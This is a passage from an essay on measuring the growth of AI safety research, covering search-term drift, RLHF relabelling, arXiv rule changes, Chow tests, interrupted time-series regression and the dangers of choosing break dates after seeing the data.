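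Running the same search over every year removes the effect of widening, but not the effect of changing vocabulary. The compiler notes that phrases such as "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising systems on tasks people cannot easily check) appear on arXiv later than the research they describe. A search that uses today's terms will miss papers from 2021 that studied the same things under other names. This makes the early counts too low and the growth too high, and it can create an apparent bend in the trend in the year when researchers settled on common terms. One test is to add the older terms and see whether the count for 2021 rises by a much larger percentage than the count for 2025.

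### Work that changes its label

Research can also move in or out of a count while the work stays the same. The clearest case is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and developers train it to give the kind those people prefer. RLHF came partly from safety research, including 2017 work by Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and others. The event database lists it as a safety topic but has no event for it after 2017, so it seems to die out on a timeline of events.

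The number of arXiv papers on RLHF and closely related methods rose from 25 in 2021 to 43 in 2022, 275 in 2023, 1,010 in 2024 and 1,777 in 2025, a 71-fold increase. Companies adopted RLHF as a standard way to train commercial chatbots, and most people working on it now would probably call it ordinary machine learning.

The growth of the whole field depends considerably on whether these papers count as safety research. It is unclear how many of them the combined search already includes, so the table gives both extremes.

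| Treatment of RLHF papers | 2021 | 2025 | Growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| All were in the combined count, and the analyst removes them | 326 | 2,036 | 58% |
| Combined count as published | 351 | 3,813 | 82% |
| None were in the combined count, and the analyst adds them | 376 | 5,590 | 96% |

OpenAI trained ChatGPT with RLHF, and ChatGPT's success gave researchers a strong commercial reason to study the technique. The number of RLHF papers rose more than sixfold in 2023. If an analyst counts all of them as safety papers, the series will show a large break after ChatGPT's release. The release may have caused that break, but some of the growth was in research on making chatbots more useful.

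Name changes can also make the field appear to shrink. In 2025 the UK AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute, and the US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. A search for "AI safety institute" would show a decline in that year even if both organisations continued the same work.

The conference table is less affected by relabelling than a keyword search, because the classifier applied one definition to all years. But the classifier used only titles and abstracts, and authors choose how to describe their work. An author might have presented the same method for resisting manipulated inputs as robustness work in 2019 and as language model safety work in 2024.

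The line fitted to 2019–2022 predicts a safety share of 1.85% for 2024, or about 165 papers, but the conferences accepted 370. For relabelling to explain the whole jump, about 205 papers, more than half of the safety papers accepted that year, would have to be work that authors would not have presented as safety a few years earlier. That seems too many, though relabelling could easily account for a few dozen. A researcher could check by asking people to classify a sample of full papers from 2019 and 2024 with the dates and abstracts removed.

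### How broad the definition is

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a CSET project that tracks research, uses a much broader definition. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* counts about 30,000 articles from 2017 to 2022 and reports growth of 315% over the period. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* counts about 45,000 articles from 2018 to 2023 and reports growth of 312%. Both work out to about 33% a year (for the first, output became 4.15 times as large over five years, and 4.15^(1/5) ≈ 1.33).

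ETO counts so many articles because its definition covers nearly everything commonly linked to AI safety, including algorithmic fairness, gender bias and explainable machine learning. The conference table puts fairness and explainability in classes separate from safety and has 215 safety papers for 2019 to 2023.

A broad definition can hide a break in the core of the field. If ETO's series grew steadily, it had roughly 9,000 articles in 2022. The narrower arXiv count more than doubled in 2023, but that was a gain of only 463 papers, or about 5% of ETO's 2022 total. A change that transformed technical safety research could therefore be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation in ETO's series. A broad definition could also make a boom in fairness research look like a boom in research on dangerous AI.

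*Still a drop in the bucket* describes an especially big jump in 2023, but the two five-year growth figures don't fit that description well. Both include the growth from 2018 to 2022. The earlier figure also includes the growth from 2017 to 2018, and the later one the growth from 2022 to 2023. Since the two figures are almost the same, growth in those two years must have been almost the same too. So either 2018 had a similarly big jump or ETO changed its figures for earlier years when it updated the data.

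The article totals make a revision more likely. At 33% growth a year, 30,000 articles in the earlier period would lead to about 40,000 in the later one, but ETO found 45,000. If the extra 5,000 had all come from 2023, growth from 2018 to 2023 would have been about 490%. A revision would not be a fault, since ETO describes its numbers as estimates from a machine-learning classifier that produces some false positives. But an analyst who combined the old edition's figures through 2022 with the new edition's figure for 2023 would create a jump in the year when many people expect one.

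### New rules at the source

Since 1 October 2026, arXiv has limited each person to submitting two papers per calendar month. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) describes the limit as a "stopgap" while arXiv works out rules for authors who use AI tools. Monthly submissions to arXiv grew about 10% a year from September 2016 (9,869) to September 2024 (20,569), then about 40% a year to September 2026 (40,363).

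AI writing tools account for part of that acceleration, so some of the recent growth in arXiv counts of safety papers probably has nothing to do with interest in safety. Dividing the safety count by all arXiv submissions in the same subjects would remove most of this effect if AI-assisted papers are about as common in safety as elsewhere.

The cap will probably have a small effect on yearly counts of safety papers, because few researchers submit more than two papers a month. The limit applies to the person who submits a paper rather than to all its authors, so the astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) expects members of large collaborations to take turns submitting. theHigherGeometer (2026), posting on a social network for mathematicians, says that rejected papers also count toward the limit, which may discourage people from submitting borderline work. A submitter who reaches the limit in December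 will have to wait until January, which would move some papers into the next year's count.

Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports a record 42,152 submissions in October, 4% more than in September. Submissions had recently been growing 40% a year, or about 3% a month, so any effect of the cap was too small to see in the first month. This doesn't show that the cap failed, because nobody knows how many papers would have come in without it.

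Earlier changes may matter more for AI safety. Gault (2026) reports that arXiv stopped accepting review articles and position papers in computer science in late 2025. In January 2026 it began requiring new authors to get an endorsement from an established one, where an academic email address had previously been enough. In May it announced one-year bans for people who submit low-quality AI-written papers. According to The Decoder, the rule on review and position papers doesn't affect regular research papers and wasn't formally new, since moderators had accepted such papers only at their discretion. But people who work on AI safety and governance write many position papers and surveys, so this rule could reduce arXiv output in their fields more than in most others.

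Counts for 2025 and 2027 are made under different rules, and the rules alone could cause a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. Because the cap began in autumn 2026, the effect of any other event at that time will also be difficult to measure from arXiv data.

### A checklist

Before treating a bend in a series as a change in the field, an analyst should:

- Find out whether anyone measured the early values at the time. If the compiler worked them out from present values, the series may miss hiring at existing organisations.
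- Check that the last year is complete, and see how much earlier editions of the same series changed after publication.
- Note when each source list begins and ends, and look for bends at those dates.
- Run the same search over every year, with old terms as well as current ones.
- Look for work that has changed its name, and calculate growth with and without it.
- Repeat the count with a narrower and a broader definition. If the bend appears under only one of them, find out which papers cause it.
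- List the dates on which journals, conferences, funders or websites changed their rules.
- Compare the series with one that somebody else built by a different method, after checking that neither compiler copied from the other.

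## Testing for a break at a date fixed in advance

A bend that passes these checks could still be noise. Any noisy series bends a little somewhere, and two lines always fit it at least as well as one. The Chow test checks whether two lines, split at a date the analyst fixed in advance, improve the fit by more than chance would explain. Hansen (1992) counts it among the most common tests in applied econometrics.

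### The Chow test

Chow (1960), in *Tests of Equality Between Sets of Coefficients in Two Linear Regressions*, asked whether additional observations belong to the same regression as the earlier ones. For a growth series on a log scale, the test works as follows:

1. Choose the date of the possible break.
2. Fit one straight line to the whole series. Square each point's distance from the line and add up the squares. The total is RSS₁ (RSS stands for residual sum of squares).
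3. Fit one line to the points before the date and another to the points after it. Add up the squared distances from both lines to get RSS₂.
4. Compute the F statistic:

F = ((RSS₁ − RSS₂)/*k*) / (RSS₂/(*n* − 2*k*))

Here *n* is the number of points and *k* is the number of coefficients in each line, which is two for a straight line (its height and its slope). The top of the fraction measures how much squared error the extra line removes for each extra coefficient. The bottom measures the scatter around the two lines for each data point beyond the number of fitted coefficients. If there was no break, both estimate the same scatter and F is usually around 1. Zivot gives the distribution of F in that case, and analysts normally report a break if F is higher than the value it would exceed only 5% of the time without one.

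These probabilities are right only if the errors are independent, meaning that a high value one year doesn't make a high value the next year more likely, and the scatter is equally large before and after the date. The analyst must also have chosen the date without looking at the series, since a date picked because the series jumps there will produce a large F too often.

### The safety share

The original calculations below apply the test to the logarithm of the safety share for 2019 to 2026, so *n* is 8 and *k* is 2. The 2023 split starts the new line in 2023, the first full year after the release of ChatGPT. The 2024 split starts it a year later to allow for a delayed response.

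| | 2023 split | 2024 split |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error around one line (RSS₁) | 0.4077 | 0.4077 |
| Squared error before the split | 0.1160 | 0.1216 |
| Squared error after the split | 0.1328 | 0.0007 |
| Squared error around two lines (RSS₂) | 0.2488 | 0.1223 |
| F | 1.3 | 4.7 |
| p-value | 0.37 | 0.09 |

For the 2024 split, the last step is:

F = ((0.4077 − 0.1223)/2) / (0.1223/4) = 0.1427 / 0.0306 = 4.7

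With two extra coefficients and four residual degrees of freedom, F has to exceed 6.94 to be significant at the 5% level, and neither split reaches that. The 2023 split gives an F of 1.3, which a series without a break would equal or exceed more than a third of the time. The 2024 split gives a larger F, which such a series would equal or exceed about one time in eleven. However, *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, the source of the conference table, singles out the rise between 2023 and 2024, so anyone who picks the 2024 split after reading it has not chosen the date independently of the data.

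When the data are split at 2024, the two trend lines are nearly parallel, with the share growing about 40% a year up to 2023 and 42% a year from 2024. Extending the earlier line to 2024 gives a share of 2.0%, while the later line starts at 4.2%. If there was a break, it was therefore a level shift that roughly doubled the share.

A result of p = 0.09 is weak evidence both for and against a break. With the same scatter, the share would have needed to jump by a factor of about 2.4 in a single year, on top of its normal growth, for F to reach 6.94, and few events could have an effect that large.

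The scatter that hides a smaller jump comes mostly from the early years. About two thirds of the squared error around the two lines of the 2024 split comes from 2020, when the conferences accepted 26 safety papers. The later points are much less noisy because they contain hundreds of papers, so the assumption of equal scatter is wrong here. The statistics program SHAZAM checks this assumption by printing the Goldfeld-Quandt statistic next to its Chow test (SHAZAM, *The Chow Test*). The statistic divides the squared error per spare data point in one period by the same figure for the other. For the 2024 split the ratio is about 60, well below the 5% threshold of 216. The threshold is so high because the later period has only three points and therefore one spare data point. The series is too short to show that its scatter changed, even though the paper counts make it obvious.

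Chow's paper also connects the test to a prediction interval, the range in which a single new observation should fall if nothing has changed. The line fitted to 2019–2023 predicts a share of 2.0% for 2024, with a 95% interval from 0.8% to 5.1%. The actual share was 4.15%, inside the interval. The share could have halved or more than tripled between 2023 and 2024 and still stayed within it.

### A fixed date can be too early

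Fixing the date in advance protects against picking a convenient one, but the date can still be wrong. *Em-ergence of the em-dash* (2026) looked for signs of AI writing in 69,632 preprints on the medical server medRxiv, using an analysis plan frozen in advance that split the data at the release of ChatGPT. The share of preprints with an em-dash in the discussion section rose from 4.23% before the release to 11.58% after it. But the yearly share stayed near 4% through 2023, doubled in 2024 and reached one in five in 2025, so the series began to change about a year after the split.

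The delay hardly mattered with nearly 70,000 preprints, because the difference was obvious. The same kind of delay could matter a lot in the conference table, where moving 2023 from the "after" group to the "before" group raises F from 1.3 to 4.7. An analyst who expects a lag should write down its length along with the event date before seeing the data. A one-year lag would have been easy to defend in late 2022, but nobody seems to have published such a plan for AI safety papers.

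### Separating a jump from faster growth

Interrupted time-series regression estimates the level shift and the slope change separately, so it can distinguish kinds of break that a Chow test cannot. Wagner, Soumerai and colleagues (2002), in *Segmented regression analysis of interrupted time series studies in medication use research*, call the design the strongest one for evaluating effects over time without random assignment. It uses the equation given earlier, in which β₂ is the level shift, β₃ is the slope change, and *D* switches from 0 to 1 at the time of the break, *T*. The fitted lines are the same two lines as in the Chow test, so testing whether β₂ and β₃ are both zero gives the same F, as Hansen notes of regressions with such on-off variables.

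For the safety share, with *T* set to the first year after each split, original calculations give:

| | 2023 split | 2024 split |
|---|---|---|
| Level shift β₂ (standard error) | 0.32 (0.37) | 0.72 (0.24) |
| Level shift as a multiple | 1.4 | 2.1 |
| Slope change β₃ (standard error) | 0.24 (0.16) | 0.01 (0.14) |
| Yearly growth before and after | 36%, then 73% | 40%, then 42% |

The standard error is the typical size of the error in an estimate. The 2023 split gives a modest jump followed by much faster growth, while the 2024 split gives a large jump and no change in the growth rate. The two splits differ only in which line includes the 2023 point.

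Even within the 2024 split, the slope change is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.36 to +0.39. If growth before the break was 40% a year, growth afterwards could be anywhere from roughly zero to more than 100%. The estimate of 0.01 is therefore weak evidence that the growth rate stayed the same rather than doubling or collapsing.

The level shift on its own has a p-value of 0.04, below the usual 5% threshold, but the Chow test for the same split gave 0.09. The Chow test covers both coefficients at once, so it averages the large jump with a slope change near zero. An analyst could use the smaller p-value only if they had chosen both 2024 and a level shift before seeing the chart.

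### Which number is the jump?

Many studies write the last term of the equation as β₃*tD* instead of β₃(*t* − *T*)*D*. The fitted lines are identical, but β₂ becomes the gap between the two lines at time zero, the start of the series, which may be years before the event. Wang, Nonzee and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretation of coefficients in segmented regression for interrupted time series analyses*, show that the jump at the event is then β₂ + β₃*T*.

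They use the Italian smoking ban as an example. When time is measured from the event, the ban coincides with an immediate drop of 0.25 in the rate of acute heart trouble (p = 0.002). The other version of the equation gives a coefficient of −0.29 (p = 0.18). Both versions fit the same two lines to the same data, but a reader who mistook the second coefficient for the immediate effect would conclude that the ban had no clear effect.

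This mistake is fairly common. *Design and statistical analysis reporting among interrupted time series studies* surveyed 153 studies of medicine use. Only 60 reported their equation and explained its coefficients, and 15 studies misread the level change in this way.

Yearly data can also make the estimated size of a jump less accurate. In *Textbooks (Including Mine) Are a Little Wrong about Interrupted Time Series*, the econometrics writer nickchk simulates an unemployment rate that jumps by 10 percentage points at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. The usual regression coefficient is 10.7 because it extends the later curve back to the last month before the jump. Subtracting the predicted value for the month before the jump from the predicted value for the month after gives the correct 10.0. The error grows with the time between observations and the steepness of the trend.

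Because the safety share has long periods and a steep trend, the estimated level shift depends on the year in which the two lines are compared. For the 2023 split, it is 37% if they are compared in 2023 and 8% if they are compared in 2022. To address this, nickchk proposes subtracting the value predicted for the last period before the event from the value predicted for the first period after it. In a growing field, this would count a year of ordinary growth as part of the effect, giving a rise of 88%. Comparing both lines in the first year after the event, as the table above does, seems more sensible.

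### Errors that persist

Interrupted time-series regression normally assumes that the errors are independent, but in a real field they are probably autocorrelated, meaning that each resembles the one before it. For example, if a large grant pays for extra researchers for three years, the number of papers will be above trend in all three. Those years contain less information than three independent high years, but an ordinary regression treats them as independent. Its standard errors are then too small, and a run of good years can look like a break. The random-growth baseline is an extreme case because its shocks never fade.

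Turner, Forbes and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of statistical methods used in the analysis of interrupted time series*, measured how serious this is by simulating 800 scenarios with 10,000 data sets each. They varied the length of the series from 6 to 100 points, the size of the break and the strength of the autocorrelation. All the methods they tried estimated the size of the break correctly on average, but most produced 95% confidence intervals that contained the true value less than 95% of the time.

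Correcting for autocorrelation requires an estimate of how strong it is, and short series don't contain enough information to provide one. *In praise of Prais‐Winsten* (Bottomley, Ooko and colleagues, 2023) lists the usual corrections as the Prais-Winsten method, which transforms the data to remove the autocorrelation; the Newey-West method, which widens the standard errors; and models that describe the errors directly. Turner and colleagues found that for fewer than 12 points, plain least squares did better than the corrections, even when the autocorrelation was strong. The standard check for autocorrelation, the Durbin-Watson test, never detected it in series that short. Even with 48 points and weak autocorrelation, the test gave the right answer only 7% of the time.

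The choice of method can change the conclusion in ordinary studies too. Turner and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which a hospital began cleaning rooms with bleach to reduce infections. The data had 10 monthly points before the change and 24 after. Depending on the method, the p-value for the immediate drop in infections ranged from 0.002 to 0.095.

Because the safety share has only eight points, plain least squares is probably the best available method, and an analyst can't check whether its errors are independent. If they are positively autocorrelated, the standard errors above understate the uncertainty, and the case for a break is weaker.

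### Two million preprints

Monthly data avoid some of these problems. Qi, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Does GenAI Rewrite How We Write*, collected about 2.1 million preprints posted on arXiv, bioRxiv (biology), medRxiv and SocArXiv (social science) between January 2016 and August 2025. They tested for breaks after the releases of OpenAI's language model GPT-3 in June 2020 and ChatGPT in November 2022. Their regression includes a separate term for the pandemic from March 2020 to June 2021 and uses standard errors that allow for some autocorrelation.

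| Repository | Published "level shift" after ChatGPT | Change in monthly slope (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | −42,045 | +477 (70) |
| bioRxiv | −2,349 | +29.6 (5.6) |
| medRxiv | −715 | +18.0 (7.9) |
| SocArXiv | −234 | +2.4 (4.6) |

The 42,045 in the arXiv row can't be a fall in monthly preprints, because arXiv received an average of only about 15,000 a month over the period. Qi and colleagues' equation uses the β₃*tD* form, so the figure is the gap between the lines in January 2016. It therefore doesn't support their reading of a short-term contraction followed by an accelerated recovery. Adding the slope change for the 83 months to December 2022 gives a drop of about 2,400 a month for arXiv and a rise of about 100 for bioRxiv. The table gives no standard errors for these sums, so neither is good evidence of a jump.

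The slope changes have the same meaning in both forms of the equation. They are clearly positive for arXiv and bioRxiv, somewhat less clearly so for medRxiv, and indistinguishable from zero for SocArXiv. The paper's summary, however, reports significant increases in all four.

The size of the arXiv change is doubtful, however. The regression fits straight lines to raw counts, and a series growing at a constant percentage rate gets steeper on that scale even without a break. At arXiv's long-run growth of about 10% a year, monthly submissions would have been rising by about 75 each month in 2016 and 160 each month in 2024. That increase is much smaller than 477, so curvature alone can't explain the result. But a slope change of +477 would have added 10,000 to the monthly total by September 2024, on top of any growth before ChatGPT. By arXiv's own count, the monthly total rose by only 10,700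 in the eight years to that date. Growth probably did speed up, but by less than the regression estimates.

The GPT-3 estimates are even harder to interpret because GPT-3 came out in the middle of the pandemic, when submissions to medRxiv surged. Qi and colleagues acknowledge the overlap and say their results "are consistent with, but do not prove" an effect of language models.

### SAT questions on Reddit

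In *Do Students Still Ask Each Other*, Koonchanok (2026) asked whether students stopped seeking help from each other once they had ChatGPT. The study used monthly data on posts from August 2021 to July 2024 on a Reddit forum about the SAT, an American university entrance exam. Koonchanok used keyword rules and a text classifier to sort the posts into 13,476 requests for explanations of particular questions and 20,897 requests for advice on strategy, such as how to plan revision.

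The analysis is much closer to the approach recommended here. It models the logarithm of the expected count and adjusts for the time of year. It also measures the slope change from the release date, so the level coefficient is the immediate jump.

| | Trend before, per month | Immediate change | Change in slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations | −0.017 (p < 0.001) | −0.075 (p = 0.29) | +0.012 (p = 0.10) |
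| Strategy | −0.009 (p = 0.10) | −0.028 (p = 0.75) | +0.044 (p < 0.001) |

Requests for explanations were already falling by about 1.7% a month before ChatGPT, and the regression shows no significant departure from that trend afterward. A plain before-and-after comparison would probably have made the decline look like an effect of ChatGPT. The slope for strategy requests clearly changed, from a fall of about 1% a month to a rise of about 3.5% a month.

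Finding no significant departure from the baseline does not show that there was none. Taken at face value, the coefficients put requests for explanations roughly 17% above the baseline by July 2024. That could be noise, but the data don't rule out a moderate effect. The estimated increase also gives some reason to doubt that ChatGPT was driving students away from the forum.

The abstract also reports no immediate decline in any subject, but the paper's results show a drop of about 14% in requests about maths (p = 0.03). The drop may well be chance, because Koonchanok tested for a jump and a slope change in each of three subjects, and one p-value of 0.03 among six tests is not very surprising.

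The baseline is fairly fragile as well. Only 16 months of data precede ChatGPT's release, so only four calendar months (August to November) appear twice in that period. Separating seasonal effects from the earlier trend therefore depends on those four months and on assuming that the seasonal pattern stayed the same after the release. The equation also has no term for autocorrelation, which probably makes the p-values too small. This matters little for the slope of strategy requests, where the evidence is strong, but it matters more for the borderline results on maths and writing.

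## Event dates chosen after seeing the data

An analyst who looks at a series before choosing a date for the Chow test will naturally pick the point where it bends most. The same bend is then both the reason for choosing the date and the evidence of a break there.

Suppose a series has no break, and a test at any one date gives a false alarm 5% of the time. Ten independent tests would give at least one false alarm 40% of the time (1 − 0.95^10 = 0.40). Tests at neighbouring dates share most of their data, so ten of them would give a false alarm somewhat less often, but a long monthly series has a hundred or more possible dates. Choosing the sharpest bend on a chart is roughly the same as running all these tests by eye and reporting only the largest result.

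### Famous events

Hansen accepts a test of a well-known event, whose date comes from history rather than from the chart, only if the analyst can argue that the data played no part in the choice of event. Economists associate the oil shock of 1974 with a slowdown in many countries, but he writes that they know of this association "simply because a slowdown did occur after the oil shock". The United States also ended the dollar's link to gold in 1971, and if output had slowed in 1972, economists would probably be testing for a break there instead. They therefore can't use the same output figures to test whether the oil shock mattered, at least with ordinary critical values.

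The release of ChatGPT is a better case than the oil shock, because it became famous within weeks for reasons that had nothing to do with safety papers. An analyst in December 2022 could have named it as a likely turning point before any of the relevant papers existed. But most people who test that date now have already seen a chart that bends upwards soon after it. Few of them test the release of GPT-3 in June 2020, after which the safety share hardly moved for a year.

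*Stop DDoS Attacking the Research Community with AI-Generated Survey Papers* (2025) shows how easily an event can be matched to a trend after the fact. It counts computer science survey papers on arXiv, finds a spike after 2022, and concludes from the timing that ChatGPT and other language models played a major role in boosting AI-generated surveys. That may well be true, but the number of surveys had been growing steeply since 2020, and the paper places the turning point only "around 2022–2023". If the turning point had come in 2021, GPT-3 would have fitted it just as well.

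### Searching for a break in GNP

Economists measured the size of this problem in the 1980s, during an argument about whether the growth of American output had changed after the Second World War. Christiano (1988), in *Searching for a Break in GNP*, used 158 quarters of gross national product (GNP), from 1948 to 1987, and worked as follows:

1. Fit a model without any break to the logarithm of GNP. Christiano used two such models. One has a steady trend with temporary departures, and the other has random growth, in which shocks last.
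2. Use each model to generate 1,000 artificial series of 158 quarters, drawing the shocks at random from the model's own errors. None of these series contains a break.
3. Calculate the F statistic for a break at every possible date in every artificial series, and see how large it gets by chance.

The table gives the F value that only 5% of the artificial series exceed, depending on how the analyst chooses the date.

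| How the analyst chooses the date | Steady trend | Random growth |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed in advance, textbook value | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| Fixed in advance at mid-sample, simulated value | 5.5 | 7.7 |
| Largest F between 1973 and 1978 | 7.3 | 9.6 |
| Largest F in the 1970s | 8.2 | 10.5 |
| Largest F at any date | 10.2 | 12.7 |

The textbook value of 3.1 is too low even for a fixed date, probably because GNP's departures from trend are autocorrelated. Choosing the date with the largest F makes false positives much more common. Comparing that F with 3.1 gives a significant break in 98% of the artificial steady-trend series and, after rounding, 100% of the random-growth series. Comparing it with the simulated values for a fixed date still gives false positives in 72% and 65%, respectively.

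Narrowing the search window doesn't solve the problem either. If the analyst searches only the six years around the oil shock and uses the simulated fixed-date values, the false-positive rate is still 17–20%, about four times what it should be.

In the real GNP data, the ordinary test is significant for breaks at five dates: early 1950, early 1965, and the second quarters of 1973, 1980 and 1981. Christiano lists the 1964 tax cut, the oil shock of the early 1970s and the financial deregulation of the 1980s as events that people might credit with changing the trend. Each date except 1950 is close to one of these events, so an economist who favoured any of these explanations could have found a significant test to support it.

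None of the five breaks is statistically significant after correcting for the search over break dates. The 1950 break has the largest F-statistic, 6.14, with a textbook p-value of 0.003. Allowing for the search raises the p-value to over 0.4 if GNP has a steady trend and to about 0.7 if it has random growth. The 1973 break has an F-statistic of 3.17 and a textbook p-value of 0.045. Its p-value is between 0.4 and 0.6 if the analyst chose that quarter by searching 1973 to 1978, and higher if the search covered the whole decade.

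Christiano points out that a researcher may sincerely report having considered only a few dates around 1973, but may have got the idea for those dates from a colleague who had looked at the whole series. The researcher can't correct for the colleague's search without knowing how wide it was.

Christiano acknowledges that the strictest correction, with its threshold of 10.2, will make the test miss many real breaks of moderate size. His results therefore show that the GNP data contain little evidence of a break, but they do not show that there was none.

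### Perron's claim and its retests

The economist Pierre Perron argued that American output follows a steady trend with one break, and that economists who ignore the break mistake the trend for random growth. He treated the 1929 crash and the 1973 oil shock as events from outside the normal course of the economy, so he used critical values that assume the break date was fixed in advance.

Christiano repeated Perron's test on postwar GNP. With the break date fixed in advance at 1973, random growth would produce a result as strong as Perron's about 8% of the time. That rises to 16% if the analyst picks the date from the six years around the oil shock, and to 23% if the analyst picks it from the whole decade. Christiano did not retest Perron's many other series and thought some of those results might survive.

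In 1992 Eric Zivot and Donald Andrews reanalysed Perron's series with a method that estimates the break date from the data and adjusts the critical values accordingly. For many of the series they found weaker evidence than Perron had, but for several, including real GNP from 1909 to 1970, they found stronger evidence. Nelson and Murray (1997), in *The Uncertain Trend in U.S. GDP*, confirm that the method picks 1929 from the data alone, because the Great Depression was large enough to stand out in a search over every date. The change in the 1970s was much smaller, so its statistical significance depended on choosing the date in advance.

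Nelson and Murray still doubt that 1929 marks a lasting break. Output was about four times as variable between 1930 and 1945 as after the war, but the tests assume constant variability. The US government also only began measuring output as it happened in 1929. Researchers reconstructed the earlier figures, partly by drawing trends between benchmark years, so the way the series was made changed at the same time as the supposed change in the economy.

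Nelson and Murray also simulated random-growth series with no break and tested them for a level shift. The test found a significant shift in about 20% of the series when they fixed the date, and in over 90% when they searched for it. They conclude that a significant level-shift term is not evidence of a permanent change.

### Choosing the form of the break

The warning applies to the safety share. The Chow test for a break starting in 2024 gave p = 0.09, but an analyst could also test for a level shift alone or a slope change alone. The original calculations below cover all three forms at two dates, using the logarithm of the share for 2019 to 2026. In the slope-only test, the line bends at the first year of the new period.

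| Form of break | p-value, new period starts 2023 | p-value, new period starts 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Level shift and slope change (Chow test) | 0.37 | 0.09 |
| Slope change only | 0.22 | 0.70 |
| Level shift only | 0.64 | 0.02 |

One of the six p-values is below 5%. An analyst could report only that one and describe a doubling of the safety share in 2024 as statistically significant. The arithmetic would be correct, but the analyst would have chosen both the date and the form after seeing the data.

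The Bonferroni correction is a rough adjustment that multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests. For the six tests in the table, that gives 0.019 × 6 = 0.11, no better than the Chow test. The correction is usually too strict when tests overlap, as these do, but it doesn't account for the earlier choices of which years to include and whether to use the count or the share.

This freedom can also hide a break. Hansen warns against trying one model after another until the test for instability is no longer significant, which is also data mining. For example, someone who wanted to show that ChatGPT made no difference could report the 0.64.

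### Choosing the lag

An analyst can also choose the response lag. Growth in the arXiv count of safety papers sped up sharply in 2023, while the conference share jumped in 2024. *A genealogy of AI safety*, the database behind the tally of governance grants, dates many events that could explain either change. The table gives the time from some of these events to the middle of each year.

| Event | Date | Months to mid-2023 | Months to mid-2024 |
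|---|---|---|---|
| The FTX Future Fund begins giving grants to AI safety | February 2022 | 17 | 29 |
| OpenAI releases ChatGPT | November 2022 | 7 | 19 |
| OpenAI announces its Superalignment team, with a promised fifth of its computing power | July 2023 | 0 | 12 |
| Governments meet at Bletchley Park for a summit on AI safety | November 2023 | too late | 8 |

Each of these events came a plausible length of time before at least one of the two jumps. An analyst who favours the FTX grants as the cause can reasonably argue that new researchers need two years to produce papers, and one who favours the Bletchley summit can just as reasonably argue that existing researchers change topic quickly.

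Using the same lag for similar series helps a little. An event should affect arXiv before it affects the conferences. ChatGPT fits this pattern well, but the Bletchley summit does not, because it came too late for the 2023 rise on arXiv. However, the FTX grants also fit. The arXiv count also grew faster in 2024 than in 2023, so it is not obvious which year contains the jump.

The apparent date can also depend on how many breaks the analyst allows. Contaldi (2026) modelled monthly submissions to the whole of arXiv from 2010 onwards and estimated when growth had changed since the pandemic. With one break, the best date is the turn of 2022 to 2023, with a plausible range from October 2022 to February 2023, which closely matches the release of ChatGPT. With two breaks, which fit the data considerably better, the first moves to mid-2022, before ChatGPT's release, and the second falls between December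 2025 and February 2026. Contaldi says that he can't separate the first break from the recovery after the pandemic. The match with ChatGPT in the one-break model is probably misleading.

Contaldi links the second break to a group of AI models released in late 2025 that could work on long tasks with little supervision. He located the break before comparing it with any release dates, which is good practice, but he chose the explanation afterwards. No detectable break followed the release of capable models in mid-2024 and mid-2025, so he suggests that AI tools affect submissions only once they can complete a research project. This is plausible, but an analyst could construct a similar explanation for whichever release came before the break.

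### Dating the event from the outcome

The problem is worst when the analyst takes the event date from the same series that the event should affect. Keigo Kusumegi and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2025 that scientists who adopt language models for writing go on to post between 24% and 89% more preprints, depending on their field and background. Because nobody had recorded when each scientist adopted a model, the study dated adoption to the first month in which a detector of AI-written text flagged one of the scientist's abstracts.

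Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026), in *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models*, argue that this rule creates an apparent effect by itself. If the detector flags each paper with probability *p*, the chance of at least one flag in a month with *n* papers is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

With *p* = 0.1, a scientist who posts one paper in a month has a 10% chance of a flag, and one who posts five has a 41% chance. The first flag therefore tends to come in a busy month. The months before it contain no flags by definition, so they tend to be quiet. After the flag, output returns to its ordinary average, which looks like an increase over the quiet month just before it. If monthly output follows a Poisson distribution, the month before the flag averages (1 − *p*) times normal output, so at *p* = 0.1 the false increase is 1/0.9 − 1, or about 11%.

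Renault and colleagues simulated 30 months of output from 100,000 authors whose productivity never changed, and repeated the simulation 1,000 times. When they dated adoption by the first flag, a standard test found a positive effect in 99.8% of the simulations. When they chose adoption dates at random, the test found one in 4.9%, about the rate a sound test should give.

They then rebuilt the original analysis from arXiv data and ran three placebo versions, none of which should have shown an effect. The first flagged papers at random. The second flagged abstracts that contained one of the ordinary words "data", "paper" or "find". The third applied the AI detector to papers from before ChatGPT.

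| Version | Average effect after "adoption" (log scale) | Increase in output |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt original analysis | 0.36 | 43% |
| Ordinary words | 0.37 | 45% |
| Random flags | 0.30 | 35% |
| Before ChatGPT | 0.11 | 12% |

Using the word "data" for the first time should not make anyone more productive, so these results cast serious doubt on the original design. They do not show that the true effect is zero, and Renault and colleagues don't claim this.

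The original team replied that summer in *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2026). They accept that the distortion is real but argue that it is too small to explain their result. They also rightly point out that if language models do raise output, any flag that tends to land in busy months will pick out many real adopters, so the placebo will contain part of the real effect. In their data, real adopters were 1.3 to 1.5 times as common among the placebo adopters as chance would predict.

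The size of the distortion depends on how often the detector flags a paper, so they ran a placebo that flagged papers at random at the detector's own rate of 14.7%. The measured effect exceeded this placebo by 0.119 on the log scale, or about 13% (95% confidence interval 0.068 to 0.169). They also used designs that avoid the problem in other ways. One identified adopters from their 2023 papers and compared their output in the first half of 2024 with the first half of 2022. Their output rose by 17%, while the same comparison on data from before ChatGPT gave a fall of about 1%. Another compared adopters with authors who had been equally productive in the same month but had no flagged papers yet, and gave a rise of about 7%.

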